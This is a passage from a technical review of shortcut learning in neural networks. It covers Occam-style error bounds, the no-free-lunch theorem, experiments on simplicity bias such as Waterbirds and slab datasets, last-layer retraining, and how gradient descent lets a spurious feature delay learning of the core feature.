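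A mild change in the data weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it. If no kind of input becomes more than w times as common as it was in training, a rule's error can't grow by more than a factor of w. In the "95%" version of Waterbirds, landbirds on water make up 3.8% of the training images and 38.9% of the test images, roughly a tenfold increase, and no other group grows by more. A rule with a bound of 0.18% would be wrong on at most about 2% of the test images, if the images within each group are of the same kind as before. In the "100%" version, the training set contains no landbirds on water, so w is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

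Rare cases are a problem even when the data don't change. With the 4,795 training images of the "95%" version, the error bound for a 100-bit rule is 1.5%. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of those images, so a rule could misclassify every new one and still satisfy the bound. Applying the formula to only the 56 training images in that group doesn't help, because it gives a limit above 100%.

### A formal definition of a shortcut

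Yang and colleagues call a rule r a shortcut for the target f* if r(x) = f*(x) for every training input x and r has a shorter description than f*, written |r| < |f*|. The code assigns one length to each rule, so a shortcut must be a different rule from the target. It therefore disagrees with the target on at least one possible input, though that input may never come up in practice.

This definition covers perfect shortcuts. An imperfect shortcut meets it only if the learner adds a list of exceptions and the two together are still shorter than the target.

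One of their two examples is the task of recognising strings of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training set contains every string of up to four characters, 31 including the empty string. Only 01 and 0011 have the right form. A rule that accepts those two strings and rejects everything else classifies the whole training set correctly, and writing it down can take fewer bits than a general procedure for comparing the two blocks. But it rejects 000111 and every longer string of the right form. This barely lowers its average accuracy, because such strings are rare. Of the 64 strings of six characters, it misclassifies only 000111.

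The other example concerns networks of nodes joined by links, with two nodes marked. In the positive training cases, all the nodes form one ring, and the marked nodes are opposite each other. In the negative cases, the nodes form two separate rings, with one marked node in each. The intended rule is to check whether the marked nodes are on the same ring, half its length apart. A simpler rule is to check whether any path connects them, which gives the right answer in every training case. It fails on a ring of 12 nodes where the marked nodes are two links apart, because they are connected but not opposite.

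More data would help with the strings but not with the rings. If the training set contained all strings of up to 20 characters, the list of accepted strings would have 10 entries and 110 characters. For strings of up to 200 characters, it would have 100 entries and 10,100 characters. The general procedure stays the same length, so it eventually becomes shorter than the list. A million more rings with opposite marked nodes would not change the length or accuracy of the connection rule. A single ring with the marked nodes next to each other and the label "no" would contradict that rule.

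### A simple world and a simple intended rule

Trusting the simplest rule on unfamiliar data requires the further assumption that the intended rule is the simplest one consistent with this particular dataset. That assumption is false in the string and ring examples. People often defend it by arguing that the world is simple on the whole, but that is a different and weaker claim.

The evidence for the weaker claim is good. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets. They counted the size of the encoded labels, the compressed network and the decompression program. For most datasets, the total was still well below the size of the uncompressed labels. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much.

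Researchers also took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, arranged the columns as if they were pixels, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. Although the tables have no spatial structure, the researchers still proved bounds that account for most of the networks' accuracy. The regularities these networks favour therefore seem to be common far outside photography.

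Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, draws a practical lesson from such results. A developer should not forbid complicated rules but should make them costly, so that the model uses them only when the data require it. His main example is a polynomial with many terms, trained to minimise

data misfit + Σ γ^j × wⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1, so higher powers of x cost more. If the data lie on a straight line, the model learns a line. If they follow a complicated curve, it pays for the higher powers. In Wilson's tests on three curves of different complexity, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every size of training set. The same reasoning gives useful guarantees for large networks. Wilson cites a proof by Lotfi and colleagues that a model with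 millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with 95% confidence.

These results show that real labels usually follow some short rule, but they don't show that the shortest one is intended. Listing 10,000 random yes-or-no labels takes about 10,000 bits. Labels that follow a 100-bit rule or a 20-bit rule can be described in far fewer, so finding that labels compress well is no evidence for either rule over the other. The labels in the "100%" version of Waterbirds would pass any compression test, since the background alone determines them. Wilson's polynomial has the same limitation. If all its training points lie between 0 and 1 and fall on a line, it will extend that line to 10, even if the true curve bends at 2.

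A simple world can make shortcuts more common. The link between cows and grass is as real and compressible as the shape of a cow. If backgrounds had no orderly relation to animals, a network could not use them to predict the label.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics reject even the weaker claim as a basis for learning, arguing that nothing in logic favours simple rules. Wolpert (1990), in *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing*, observed that nobody had ever proved Occam's razor in full generality from first principles. Theorems by Schaffer in 1994 and Wolpert in 1996 showed that no such proof is possible without further assumptions. If all possible yes-or-no problems count equally, every learner averages 50% accuracy on examples it has not seen.

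The proof is mainly a counting argument. Mingard and colleagues studied rules on 7-bit strings, which have 128 possible inputs. If 64 of them are labeled, there are 2^64 ways to label the rest. For any one of the remaining inputs, half of these labelings assign it yes and half assign it no, so any prediction is right in exactly half of them. On average, then, a learner that always chose the most complicated rule that fits the known labels would do as well on the remaining inputs as one that chose the simplest.

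This is consistent with the Occam bound, which holds for every distribution and every target but is useful only if some short rule fits the data. With 10,000 random labels, the chance that any rule of 100 bits or fewer fits them all is at most 2^100 / 2^10,000, which is effectively zero.

Goldblum and colleagues reply by questioning the assumption that all problems count equally. Nearly all possible labelings are random noise, so an average over them says little about the problems that people actually have. They make the connection explicit with a theorem of their own. It measures a classifier by its cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the examples, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. With C possible labels, an even guess scores ln C, and lower scores are better. If the labels are random, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier satisfies

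cross-entropy ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K + 2 log₂ K + log(1/δ) + c)

where K is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language. With two labels, 10,000 examples and δ of 0.01, a 100-bit classifier can improve on the guesser's score of 0.693 by only about 0.008, leaving c aside. Learning is impossible here because the labels can't be compressed, and real labels can be.

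The reply succeeds against the theorem as an objection to machine learning in general, but it doesn't extend to shortcuts, and Goldblum and colleagues don't claim that it does. They distinguish problems that a learner can't solve from test cases drawn from outside its training distribution. The counting argument still applies to those cases in a weaker form. When the training data contain no landbirds on water, they don't constrain the labels of such images. Assuming that the labels follow some short rule excludes nearly all possible labelings, but it leaves both "water means waterbird" and the intended rule.

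### Two versions of Occam's razor

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued in 1999 that people use the name "Occam's razor" for two different principles. The first is that, of two models with the same error on new data, the simpler is preferable because simplicity is desirable in itself. Domingos accepts this, regarding it as a preference for models that people can understand. The second is that, of two models with the same error on the training data, the simpler is likely to have a lower error on new data. He considers this unfounded as a universal rule, and concludes from a review of experiments that it also fails as a practical heuristic.

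The Occam bound gives the shorter rule a lower upper limit on its error, but not necessarily a lower error, so it doesn't prove the principle that Domingos rejects. If the intended rule generated the labels, its error is zero, although its bound is 0.74%. A 20-bit rule that happens to fit the training data might have a bound of only 0.18% and still be wrong in 0.1% of cases.

The proof also uses no property of short rules except that there are few of them. Cosma Shalizi's *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* shows this with a deliberately absurd example. Number all possible rules, and allow only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m no greater than n, the number of examples. For m = 7, the rule's number already has nearly 700,000 digits. There are only 1,229 primes up to 10,000, so if one of these rules fits 10,000 examples, the same argument limits its error to about 0.12% with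 99% confidence, which is a tighter bound than the one for the 20-bit shortcut. These rules are simple if simplicity means program length, since a program only has to contain the prime and the formula, but they may still be extremely complex by sensitivity or frequency.

Domingos goes further in *Beyond Occam's Razor*, arguing that a rule's expected error depends on how the learner found it. A rule that fits after a search through ten candidates is more credible than the same rule after a search through ten million, because the larger search is more likely to find a rule that fits by chance. The football letters are worthless for the same reason if the stranger wrote to enough people. Two versions of this idea significantly improved the accuracy of a rule-learning program.

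Experiments support simplicity more than Domingos's verdict suggests. In *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, Esmeir and Markovitch (2007) studied decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of questions about it. For many real datasets, they sampled trees that fit the training data and compared size with accuracy. Smaller trees tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was statistically significant for most of the datasets. This is compatible with Domingos's claim that Occam's razor is not universal, but it is evidence against abandoning simplicity as a heuristic.

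Philosophers have mostly asked whether any of this justifies the preference for simplicity or only shows that it often works. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kelly (2005) asks how a fixed preference for simple theories could help anyone find a truth that may be complex, and dismisses the textbook answers as "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a reply to the philosopher Herrmann, disputes much of his reasoning but agrees that learners which find short rules give no epistemic justification for Occam's razor.

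Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, gives a qualified defence of preferring simplicity that doesn't assume the truth is simple. The defence concerns the simplicity of a whole class of rules, not of any single rule, as measured by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane in two have a VC dimension of 3, because they can label three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways but can't label any four points in all sixteen. If a class has a low VC dimension and there are enough examples, the rule with the fewest training errors is probably almost as accurate as the best rule in the class. Anyone who wants this guarantee therefore has a reason to choose a simple class.

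The guarantee is relative to the other rules in the class, and even the best rule in a simple class may be bad. Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, points out that the training error will probably reveal this, because every rule in such a class has a training error close to its true error. This check fails for a shortcut, as does a held-back test set, because a shortcut has low error on all data similar to the training data. Sterkenburg acknowledges that a change of distribution threatens the definition of "true error" itself, which is an average over one fixed distribution.

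### When the intended rule is the simplest

The intended rule is the simplest one consistent with the training data when the data contain at least one counterexample to every shorter rule. If the intended rule takes 100 bits, at most 2^99 rules are shorter, and each disagrees with it on some input. If the shorter rules' outputs were random, each new example would eliminate about half of the rules remaining, and around 100 examples would be enough to eliminate them all.

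Real shortcuts rely on correlations that hold across the training data, so their answers aren't random. A rule that is wrong on 1% of the training distribution has almost no chance of fitting 10,000 examples perfectly. But a rule that is wrong only on inputs the training distribution never produces will fit any number of training examples, so the variety of the data matters more than the quantity.

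Variety in the data helps even if the learner patches a shortcut instead of dropping it. Suppose the data come from five sources, each with its own 20-bit shortcut, such as a different kind of marker in each hospital's X-rays. A rule that combines all five needs 100 bits for the shortcuts alone, and more to recognise which source an image came from. A 100-bit intended rule that works for every source is therefore shorter. Many exceptions scattered through the data have a similar effect, because a learner that keeps the shortcut has to list them, while the intended rule stays the same length.

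Adding sources does not remove a correlation they all share, such as the one between cows and grass. Someone then has to find exceptions or prevent the learner from using the background. Yang and colleagues take the second approach with language models by limiting which text the model can read at each step.

The premise is also harder to satisfy when the intended rule is long. A short program can compare a block of zeros with a block of ones, so moderately varied data can make every alternative rule longer. "Waterbird" is a category people made by grouping many different birds, and recognising all of them in photographs probably takes a very long description in any code that wasn't designed for birds. Many shortcuts could include a long list of exceptions and still be shorter than that description.

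A developer can rarely check the premise by comparing lengths, but she can look for inputs where a suspected shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, and check whether the training data include any.

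## Experiments on whether the simplest feature wins outright

Nobody can list every feature of a natural photograph that predicts its label, so it is hard to tell which ones a network uses. Researchers therefore build datasets whose predictive features they control. They train a network on data in which several features predict the same label, then test it on data in which those features predict different labels. In the best-known of these experiments, networks relied only on the simplest feature. Later work found less extreme results, and showed that a network can contain most of what it needs to use a better feature and still not use that feature.

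### One linear feature among many slabs

Harshay Shah and colleagues built the main dataset in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* so that each input is a list of 50 numbers, or features, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. One feature is "linear", with values between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. The other 49 are "5-slab" features, on which the two classes occupy five alternating bands, so separating them takes four cuts. The researchers then rotated the data at random so that no single number in a network's input corresponds to one feature.

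To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues shuffle one or more of them across the test examples. Each example keeps its label and its other features but receives each shuffled feature's value from another example. If accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance here, the remaining features contribute nothing to the network's answers. If accuracy doesn't change, the answers don't depend on the shuffled features. The researchers also compare the network's raw scores before and after shuffling, since a feature could affect the network's confidence without changing any answer.

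Shuffling the linear feature reduced the accuracy of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to chance. Shuffling all 49 slab features at once changed neither the networks' answers nor the distribution of their scores. The result was the same for a network with 2,000 hidden units and data with one linear feature and 249 slab features. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

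Whether the networks use a feature depends on how simple it is compared with the others. In another dataset, which had one 5-slab feature and many 7-slab features, the networks used only the 5-slab feature, although they had ignored 5-slab features when a linear one was available.

A theorem in the paper shows how this can happen. Its data contain one linear feature, equal to +1 or −1, and one 3-slab feature, and the rest is noise. The 3-slab feature is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 with equal probability for positive ones. The network has one hidden layer and starts from small random weights. Every example that activates a hidden unit pushes the unit's weight on the linear feature in the same direction. On the slab feature, positive examples at +1 push the weight one way and those at −1 push it back, so their effects nearly cancel. By the time the network classifies new examples almost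 perfectly, its weights on the linear feature exceed those on the slab by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the length of the input. The proof follows training only up to about this point, so it does not rule out a later role for the slab.

### When the simple feature is less accurate

In these datasets, the linear feature is a perfect shortcut, so a network that uses only this feature has no training errors to correct. Shah and colleagues also tested an imperfect shortcut. In 10% of the examples, they drew the linear feature's value at random from between −0.1 and 0.1, where it is unrelated to the label. A rule that uses only this feature can do no better than chance on those examples, so its accuracy is at most 95%. Each of the 49 other features was a 7-slab feature that allowed 100% accuracy.

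The experiment used six networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units, each trained with the best of 180 combinations of training settings. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and shuffling the linear feature reduced it to 50%. Such networks reached about 100% when trained on slabs alone with the same number of examples.

The networks' accuracy on the training data was 98.4% to 99.9%, higher than the linear feature alone could give. They had apparently memorised most of the examples that feature could not classify instead of learning a slab. The linear feature was uninformative for about 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples, and recording their labels takes about 4,000 bits. A rule based on a 7-slab feature needs six cut points instead of one, which might add only a hundred bits or so. A learner that minimised total description length would therefore have chosen a slab.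 The networks' preference for the linear feature made them less accurate than such a learner would have been, even on new data from the training distribution.

### Digits joined to photographs

To test larger networks, Shah and colleagues made collages that each join a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs the digit 0 with automobiles, and the other pairs the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, learned to classify the collages perfectly. Shuffling the digits reduced all four to about chance accuracy, while shuffling the photographs had no effect. Two other pairings of digits and photographs gave the same result. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to learn from, so the photographs were informative too.

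The NeurIPS reviewers of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* mostly liked the experiments but disagreed about how much they showed. One objected that anybody can construct a dataset on which a learner that favours simplicity will fail, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply, so the researchers needed to show that their datasets were realistic. The same reviewer noted that the paper does not justify treating digits as simpler than photographs. Another lowered the paper's score because, in their view, the researchers had not dealt with complaints about overclaiming.

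The objection is fair against the paper's broader suggestion that simplicity bias accounts for many failures of real networks, but it is weaker against the noisy version. The no-free-lunch theorems guarantee that every learner fails on some dataset, but not that the dataset will be as easy as this one, where the networks learned the better features whenever the worse one was absent.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

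Two common ways of making networks more reliable did not help on these datasets. One is to train several networks separately and average their predictions. This worked well when all the features were equally simple 5-slabs, because networks with different random starting weights learned different slabs. After training on a small sample, a single network was right about 75% of the time, and an ensemble of ten did about 20 percentage points better. But when Shah and colleagues added a linear feature that was uninformative in half the cases, every network relied on it and they all made the same mistakes. Ensembles of three, five and ten scored 75%, the same as single networks.

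The other method, adversarial training, trains the network on inputs altered slightly to increase its error as much as possible. Shah and colleagues tried it on data with ten 5-slab features, whose bands lay close together, and ten 7-slab features, whose bands lay further apart. A network that used only the 5-slabs could withstand alterations of up to 0.30, and one that used all the features could withstand up to 0.62. Networks trained against alterations of up to 0.25 succeeded by combining several 5-slabs, but still did not use the 7-slabs. At 0.30 and above, where they would have needed the 7-slabs, training failed and accuracy stayed at 50%.

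The evidence from the collages is less clear. Shah and colleagues write that adversarially trained networks continued to ignore the photographs, but their table gives an accuracy of about 50% after shuffling the photographs, which would mean the networks relied on them. The table also gives about 50% for ordinary networks, which contradicts the paper's main result, so the table's heading is probably a mistake.

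### How general the theorem is

Exclusive reliance on a linear feature is not peculiar to slabs, as the theorem of Morwani and colleagues about infinitely wide networks shows. Besides the conditions described earlier, such as features that are independent once the label is known, the theorem makes three demanding assumptions:

- The linear feature separates the classes perfectly. Positive examples have values of at least γ and negative ones of at most −γ, where γ is 1 or more.
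- On every other feature, some negative examples lie at 0 and some positive ones at +1 and −1.
- The network's initial weights have a scale at which the hidden units change substantially during training.

The first two assumptions make the linear feature stronger as well as simpler, because it leaves a gap of at least 2 between the classes and no other feature leaves a gap of more than 1. Morwani and colleagues also prove a version for networks whose hidden weights barely change during training, but it covers only one narrow family of datasets and requires γ to be at least 7. The theorems therefore don't show that a network would rely on a weak linear feature over a strong slab.

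The researchers also tested real images, using a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They kept the ResNet-50 fixed and trained a small network on the 2,048 numbers it computes for each image. On Waterbirds, the small network's answers depended almost entirely on three directions among these numbers. Swapping the values along those three directions between images reduced its accuracy from 91.9% to 62.5%, while swapping everything else reduced it only to 91.5%. On a two-class set of ordinary photographs, a single direction accounted for most of the answers.

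This result is weaker than the theorem's conclusion in two respects. Swapping the supposedly unused part of the Waterbirds images changed the network's scores by about 25%, so the network had not ignored it completely. Also, a direction among ResNet-50's outputs may combine information about the bird and the background, so a network that depends on few directions does not necessarily depend on the background.

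### Predictivity and availability

A feature can also win because it is prominent. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label in the training data) from its availability (how easily a given learner can extract it from the input). Earlier research had systematically varied predictivity, and their experiments vary both.

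Their artificial data contain two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matches it at most that often. To produce the input, the researchers multiply each number by its own constant and by a random 100-dimensional vector, then add the results. A larger constant makes a feature more available without changing how well it predicts the label. The two features are equally simple when measured by the number of cuts.

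Some use of the shortcut is correct, because even the less reliable feature carries information. The researchers therefore compare each network with the statistically optimal rule:

shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − optimal rule's reliance on it

The experiments measured reliance by checking whether a model's answers followed the sign of the shortcut or the sign of the core feature over a grid of test cases. If the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, the optimal rule in this set-up gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight. Trained networks gave the shortcut more weight than the optimal rule does when its constant was larger, and when the constant was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut than on the more reliable core feature. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear models had little bias, but adding a single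 hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units produced it.

Hermann and colleagues support this with a theory of very wide networks. In a linear network, changing the availability of one feature affects the predictions as much as changing that of the other. In a ReLU network, the predictions are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

a × μ

where a is the feature's constant and μ measures how far apart it puts the two classes, relative to its spread. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore gains the upper hand when its constant is about 1.24 times as large. If it were right only 60% of the time, it would need a constant about five times as large. These figures indicate which way a network leans, not how far. The theory relies on several approximations, and the difference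 between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity it analyses, so near the balance point the effect may be tiny.

The size of a feature in an image has a similar effect. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label, and a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was somewhat less reliable. With Waterbirds, they made the background less available by enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour. Each change improved accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds. A network may therefore rely on the background partly because it fills most of the picture and the bird is small.

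### Ranking features that are equally predictive

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images in which several features each predicted the label perfectly, then ranked the features by how much the networks used them. Suppose every training image with label 1 shows a red square and every image with label 2 shows a green ellipse. A network trained on these images will label a red ellipse 1 if it uses colour and 2 if it uses shape. The researchers tested every combination, with three labels and four features: colour, size, shape and orientation.

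All three architectures tested relied far more on colour than on any other feature. A fully connected network and a vision transformer (a transformer that processes pieces of an image) followed colour almost perfectly, and their answers matched the other features only a third of the time, as expected by chance. A ResNet-20 also relied mainly on colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, size became the dominant feature.

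Photographs of faces gave a less extreme result. Ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, and the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no feature dominated. The three features together could not explain the networks' perfect accuracy on images like the training ones, so the networks must also have used something the researchers had not labeled. The order was stable across ten random initializations and across architectures. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks favor features with lower Kolmogorov complexity because more settings of the weights implement them, which agrees with the architectural explanation of simplicity bias.

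The experiments with faces show that networks do not always rely on the simplest feature alone. The features in the artificial images are cleanly separable, but a face has many overlapping clues, and networks used several of them.

### Features that a network contains but does not use

The shuffling test examines only a network's answers, so it can't show whether the layers before the last one compute a feature that the answers don't reflect. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) looked for such features.

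The last layer of most image classifiers computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The researchers train a network in the usual way, freeze every layer except this one, and discard its weights. They then fit new weights by logistic regression, a standard linear method, on a small set of images in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. The frozen layers don't change, so if the refitted network can recognise the core feature, those layers must already have contained the information.

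They first checked what ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks had learned from Waterbirds by testing them on birds against plain grey backgrounds. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Natural backgrounds | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
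| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background did badly when the background was misleading, but recognised birds on a grey background about as well as the other networks did. It had learned to identify birds, but gave more weight to the background when the two conflicted. A network's score for a whole image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background separately, as one would expect if both contribute and the background has too much weight.

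The last row of the table suggests that worst-group accuracy does not directly measure shortcut learning. The network in that row could not have learned a correlation with backgrounds, yet it did barely better on natural images than the network trained on the "95%" version. Unfamiliar backgrounds can lower a network's accuracy even if it has learned no shortcut.

Pretraining on ImageNet might also explain the result, since ImageNet contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on collages like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each collage showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half, which determined the label, showed another digit, an item of clothing or a CIFAR-10 photograph.

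When the top digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. Refitting the last layer still gave high accuracy when the bottom half was a digit or clothing, but it worked much less well for photographs, where the difference in complexity was greatest. When the top digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, refitting gave almost the same accuracy as training a network without the top digit, even for photographs. The researchers also compared the results with another baseline to check that the network had learned about the bottom half during training.

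These results are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, who used only perfect correlations in their collages and looked only at the networks' answers. But they change the interpretation, because even when a network's decisions did not depend on the photograph, in many cases its inner layers still represented it.

### Using simple features first

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, studied collages of a digit and a photograph, labelled by whether the photograph showed an automobile, truck, cat or dog. In training, the digit 1 appeared only with automobiles and cats, and another digit appeared only with trucks and dogs. The digit, which is the simple feature, therefore narrows the answer to two labels, and the network needs the photograph to choose between them.

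Du then combined digits and photographs freely. When the digit was 1, the network predicted "automobile" or "cat" 99.7% of the time, whatever the photograph showed. It labeled 99% of the dogs as cats. Overall accuracy was 49.2%, close to the 50% that would result from always using the digit to narrow the labels to two and then choosing the one more similar to the photograph. But the network distinguished vehicles from animals correctly in 96.8% of cases, so it also relied heavily on the photographs.

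In the reverse arrangement, where the digit alone determined the label, the network made almost no use of the photographs. It behaved like a decision tree that splits on the simplest feature first and uses a more complex one only if the label is still undetermined.

Refitting the last layer raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, well short of the 87.8% reached by a network trained on photographs alone. Du concludes that refitting is insufficient when the spurious correlation is perfect, and suggests that the intermediate layers may have lost some of the information. That is plausible, but refitting recovers only what a weighted sum of the last layer's inputs can express, so the network may still contain the missing information in a form that a linear method can't extract.

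### Ignored, underweighted or learned late

The simplest feature wins outright in some cases but not in others. Networks ignore a complex feature in their decisions when a much simpler one predicts the label perfectly. The noisy slabs experiments show that they can do so even when the simple feature is less accurate than the complex one. But when the correlation is imperfect and the features are parts of real images, the usual problem is that the network has learned the core feature and gives it too little weight. This is the best-supported description of what happens on Waterbirds.

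The noisy slabs are an exception to the pattern in the collages, where the network learned the photograph when only 1% of examples were contrary. This is probably because the slabs' bands alternate symmetrically around zero, so the two classes have the same average and a crude linear approximation does not help the network tell them apart. A photograph of a truck, by contrast, probably differs from one of an automobile in many small ways that each help a little.

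Most of these experiments examined finished networks, so they are poor evidence about whether complex features are learned late. Two results do count against the idea that a network would start using the better feature if it trained for longer. Shah and colleagues trained networks on the noisy data for up to 10 million updates, and the networks still did not use the slabs. They also started some networks from weights that already classified the data perfectly using slabs, then continued training with a linear feature added. These networks came to use the linear feature as well. When the starting weights were an even mixture of the slab solution and random values, or closer to random, the networks stopped using the slabs altogether.

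The networks in all these studies are small or old by current standards. A large vision model pretrained on varied images would probably start with many core features, so it would be more likely to underweight them than to miss them entirely. Morwani and colleagues point out that such models learn rich features, but that fine-tuning on a small dataset may leave many of them unused. Their Waterbirds experiment gives a modest example, in which ResNet-50 supplied 2,048 numbers but the network trained on top of it depended mainly on three directions.

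Long training may have failed on the noisy data because memorisation had already removed most of the errors from which the networks could have learned a slab. Pezeshki and colleagues describe a related effect, "gradient starvation", in which one feature reduces the training error and leaves little signal for learning the others.

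## How a shortcut keeps a better feature from being learned

How much signal a shortcut leaves for learning a better feature depends on how many training examples contradict the shortcut and how long training lasts.

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise cross-entropy. With two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, the model computes a score f for each input and predicts the label with the same sign. The margin m = y × f is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the example's pull on the weights is proportional to

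1 / (1 + e^m)

which is also the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. An example with a margin of 0 has a pull of 0.5. At a margin of 4.6 the pull is only 0.01, so the example has almost stopped affecting the model. At a margin of −2.6 it is 0.93.

### Two features and two weights

A linear model with two weights is enough to show the process. Each input has a core feature, β_c·y, and a spurious feature, β_s·a, where a is +1 or −1 and equals y in 95% of the examples. Let β_c = 1 and β_s = 2. The core feature always predicts y correctly, but the spurious feature is twice as large. In the terms of Hermann and colleagues, the spurious feature is less predictive and more available. The model's score is w_c times the core feature plus w_s times the spurious feature.

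Both weights start at zero, so every example counts equally in the first update. Every example pushes w_c up by 1 unit. For w_s, 95% of examples push up by 2 units and 5% push down by 2, which averages to 1.8 units up. The first step therefore moves the weights in the direction (1, 1.8). The margin becomes proportional to 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 on majority examples and 1 − 3.6 = −2.6 on minority examples, so the model misclassifies the minority examples from the first step.

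The majority examples then contribute less to the gradient. They had been increasing the core weight as well as the shortcut weight, so the core weight grows more slowly too. The table shows how many steps of gradient descent the core weight needs to reach 1 and 2, with a step size of 0.1.

| Shortcut agrees with the label | Steps until w_c = 1 | Steps until w_c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | about 27 | about 84 |
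| 95% of the time | about 70 | about 240 |
| Always | about 300 | about 44,000 |

The core feature is identical in all three rows, and only the shortcut differs. In the first row, the shortcut is useless and its weight stays at zero.

In the 95% case, the minority examples eventually reverse the process. Their margin falls for about 40 steps, to −1.1. By then they pull much harder on the weights than the majority examples do, pushing the core weight up and the shortcut's weight down. The shortcut's weight peaks after about 100 steps, and the model classifies the minority correctly after a little more than 200. Stopping training at step 40 would leave a model that classifies every majority example correctly and every minority example incorrectly.

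Soudry and colleagues proved where such a model ends up. When a linear rule can classify all the training data, long training brings the weights ever closer in direction to the maximum-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. With minority examples present, the weights must satisfy both

w_c + 2w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − 2w_s ≥ 1

and the smallest weights that do so are (1, 0), the core feature alone. With no minority examples only the first condition applies. The smallest weights are then (0.2, 0.4), because the larger feature provides more margin for each unit of weight. If someone flips a, this solution gives a margin of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it fails on every such case.

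A single counterexample changes the destination from (0.2, 0.4) to (1, 0) but barely affects how fast the model gets there. If one example in 10,000 contradicted the shortcut instead of one in 20, the model would take hundreds of times as many steps to get the minority right. Even after that, it approaches (1, 0) slowly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) proves that in a simple network the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of training time. In the two-weight model, the shortcut's weight settles near 0.74 while the core weight keeps growing, so the shortcut matters less and less but never disappears.

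Training for longer therefore helps only if the data contain counterexamples. Without them, it makes the model more confident in the same mixture of features. Even with them, it may fail if the network is large enough to memorise the counterexamples, as the networks trained on noisy slabs apparently did, whereas a model with two weights can fit them only by using the core feature.

### When the minority gets worse first

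The early fall in the minority's margin doesn't require extreme numbers. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for it in very wide networks. If ρ is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, the condition is

k_s × (2ρ − 1) > k_c

where k_s and k_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. When it holds, the expected loss on majority examples immediately falls below log 2, the loss of an even guess, and the expected loss on minority examples rises above it.

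A feature's strength is how much a training step on one example changes another example's score through that feature. In the two-weight model, it is the square of the feature's size, so k_s = 4 and k_c = 1, and the left side of the condition is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. The margins of 4.6 and −2.6 are 1 + 3.6 and 1 − 3.6. With these strengths, the condition holds for any shortcut that agrees with the label more than 62.5% of the time. At 95% agreement, the spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core one. If the two are equally strong, no correlation satisfies the condition, so a high correlation alone doesn't make the minority's loss rise.

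The theorem guarantees this only for an initial period of unspecified length. It also assumes that separate sets of parameters handle the two features and that each feature's strength is the same in every example. Fazla and Hashemi checked the order of learning in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. They cut out the bird and the background from images of landbirds on land and fed each part to the network at intervals during training. The score from the background alone settled much sooner than the score from the bird alone.

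### Gradient starvation

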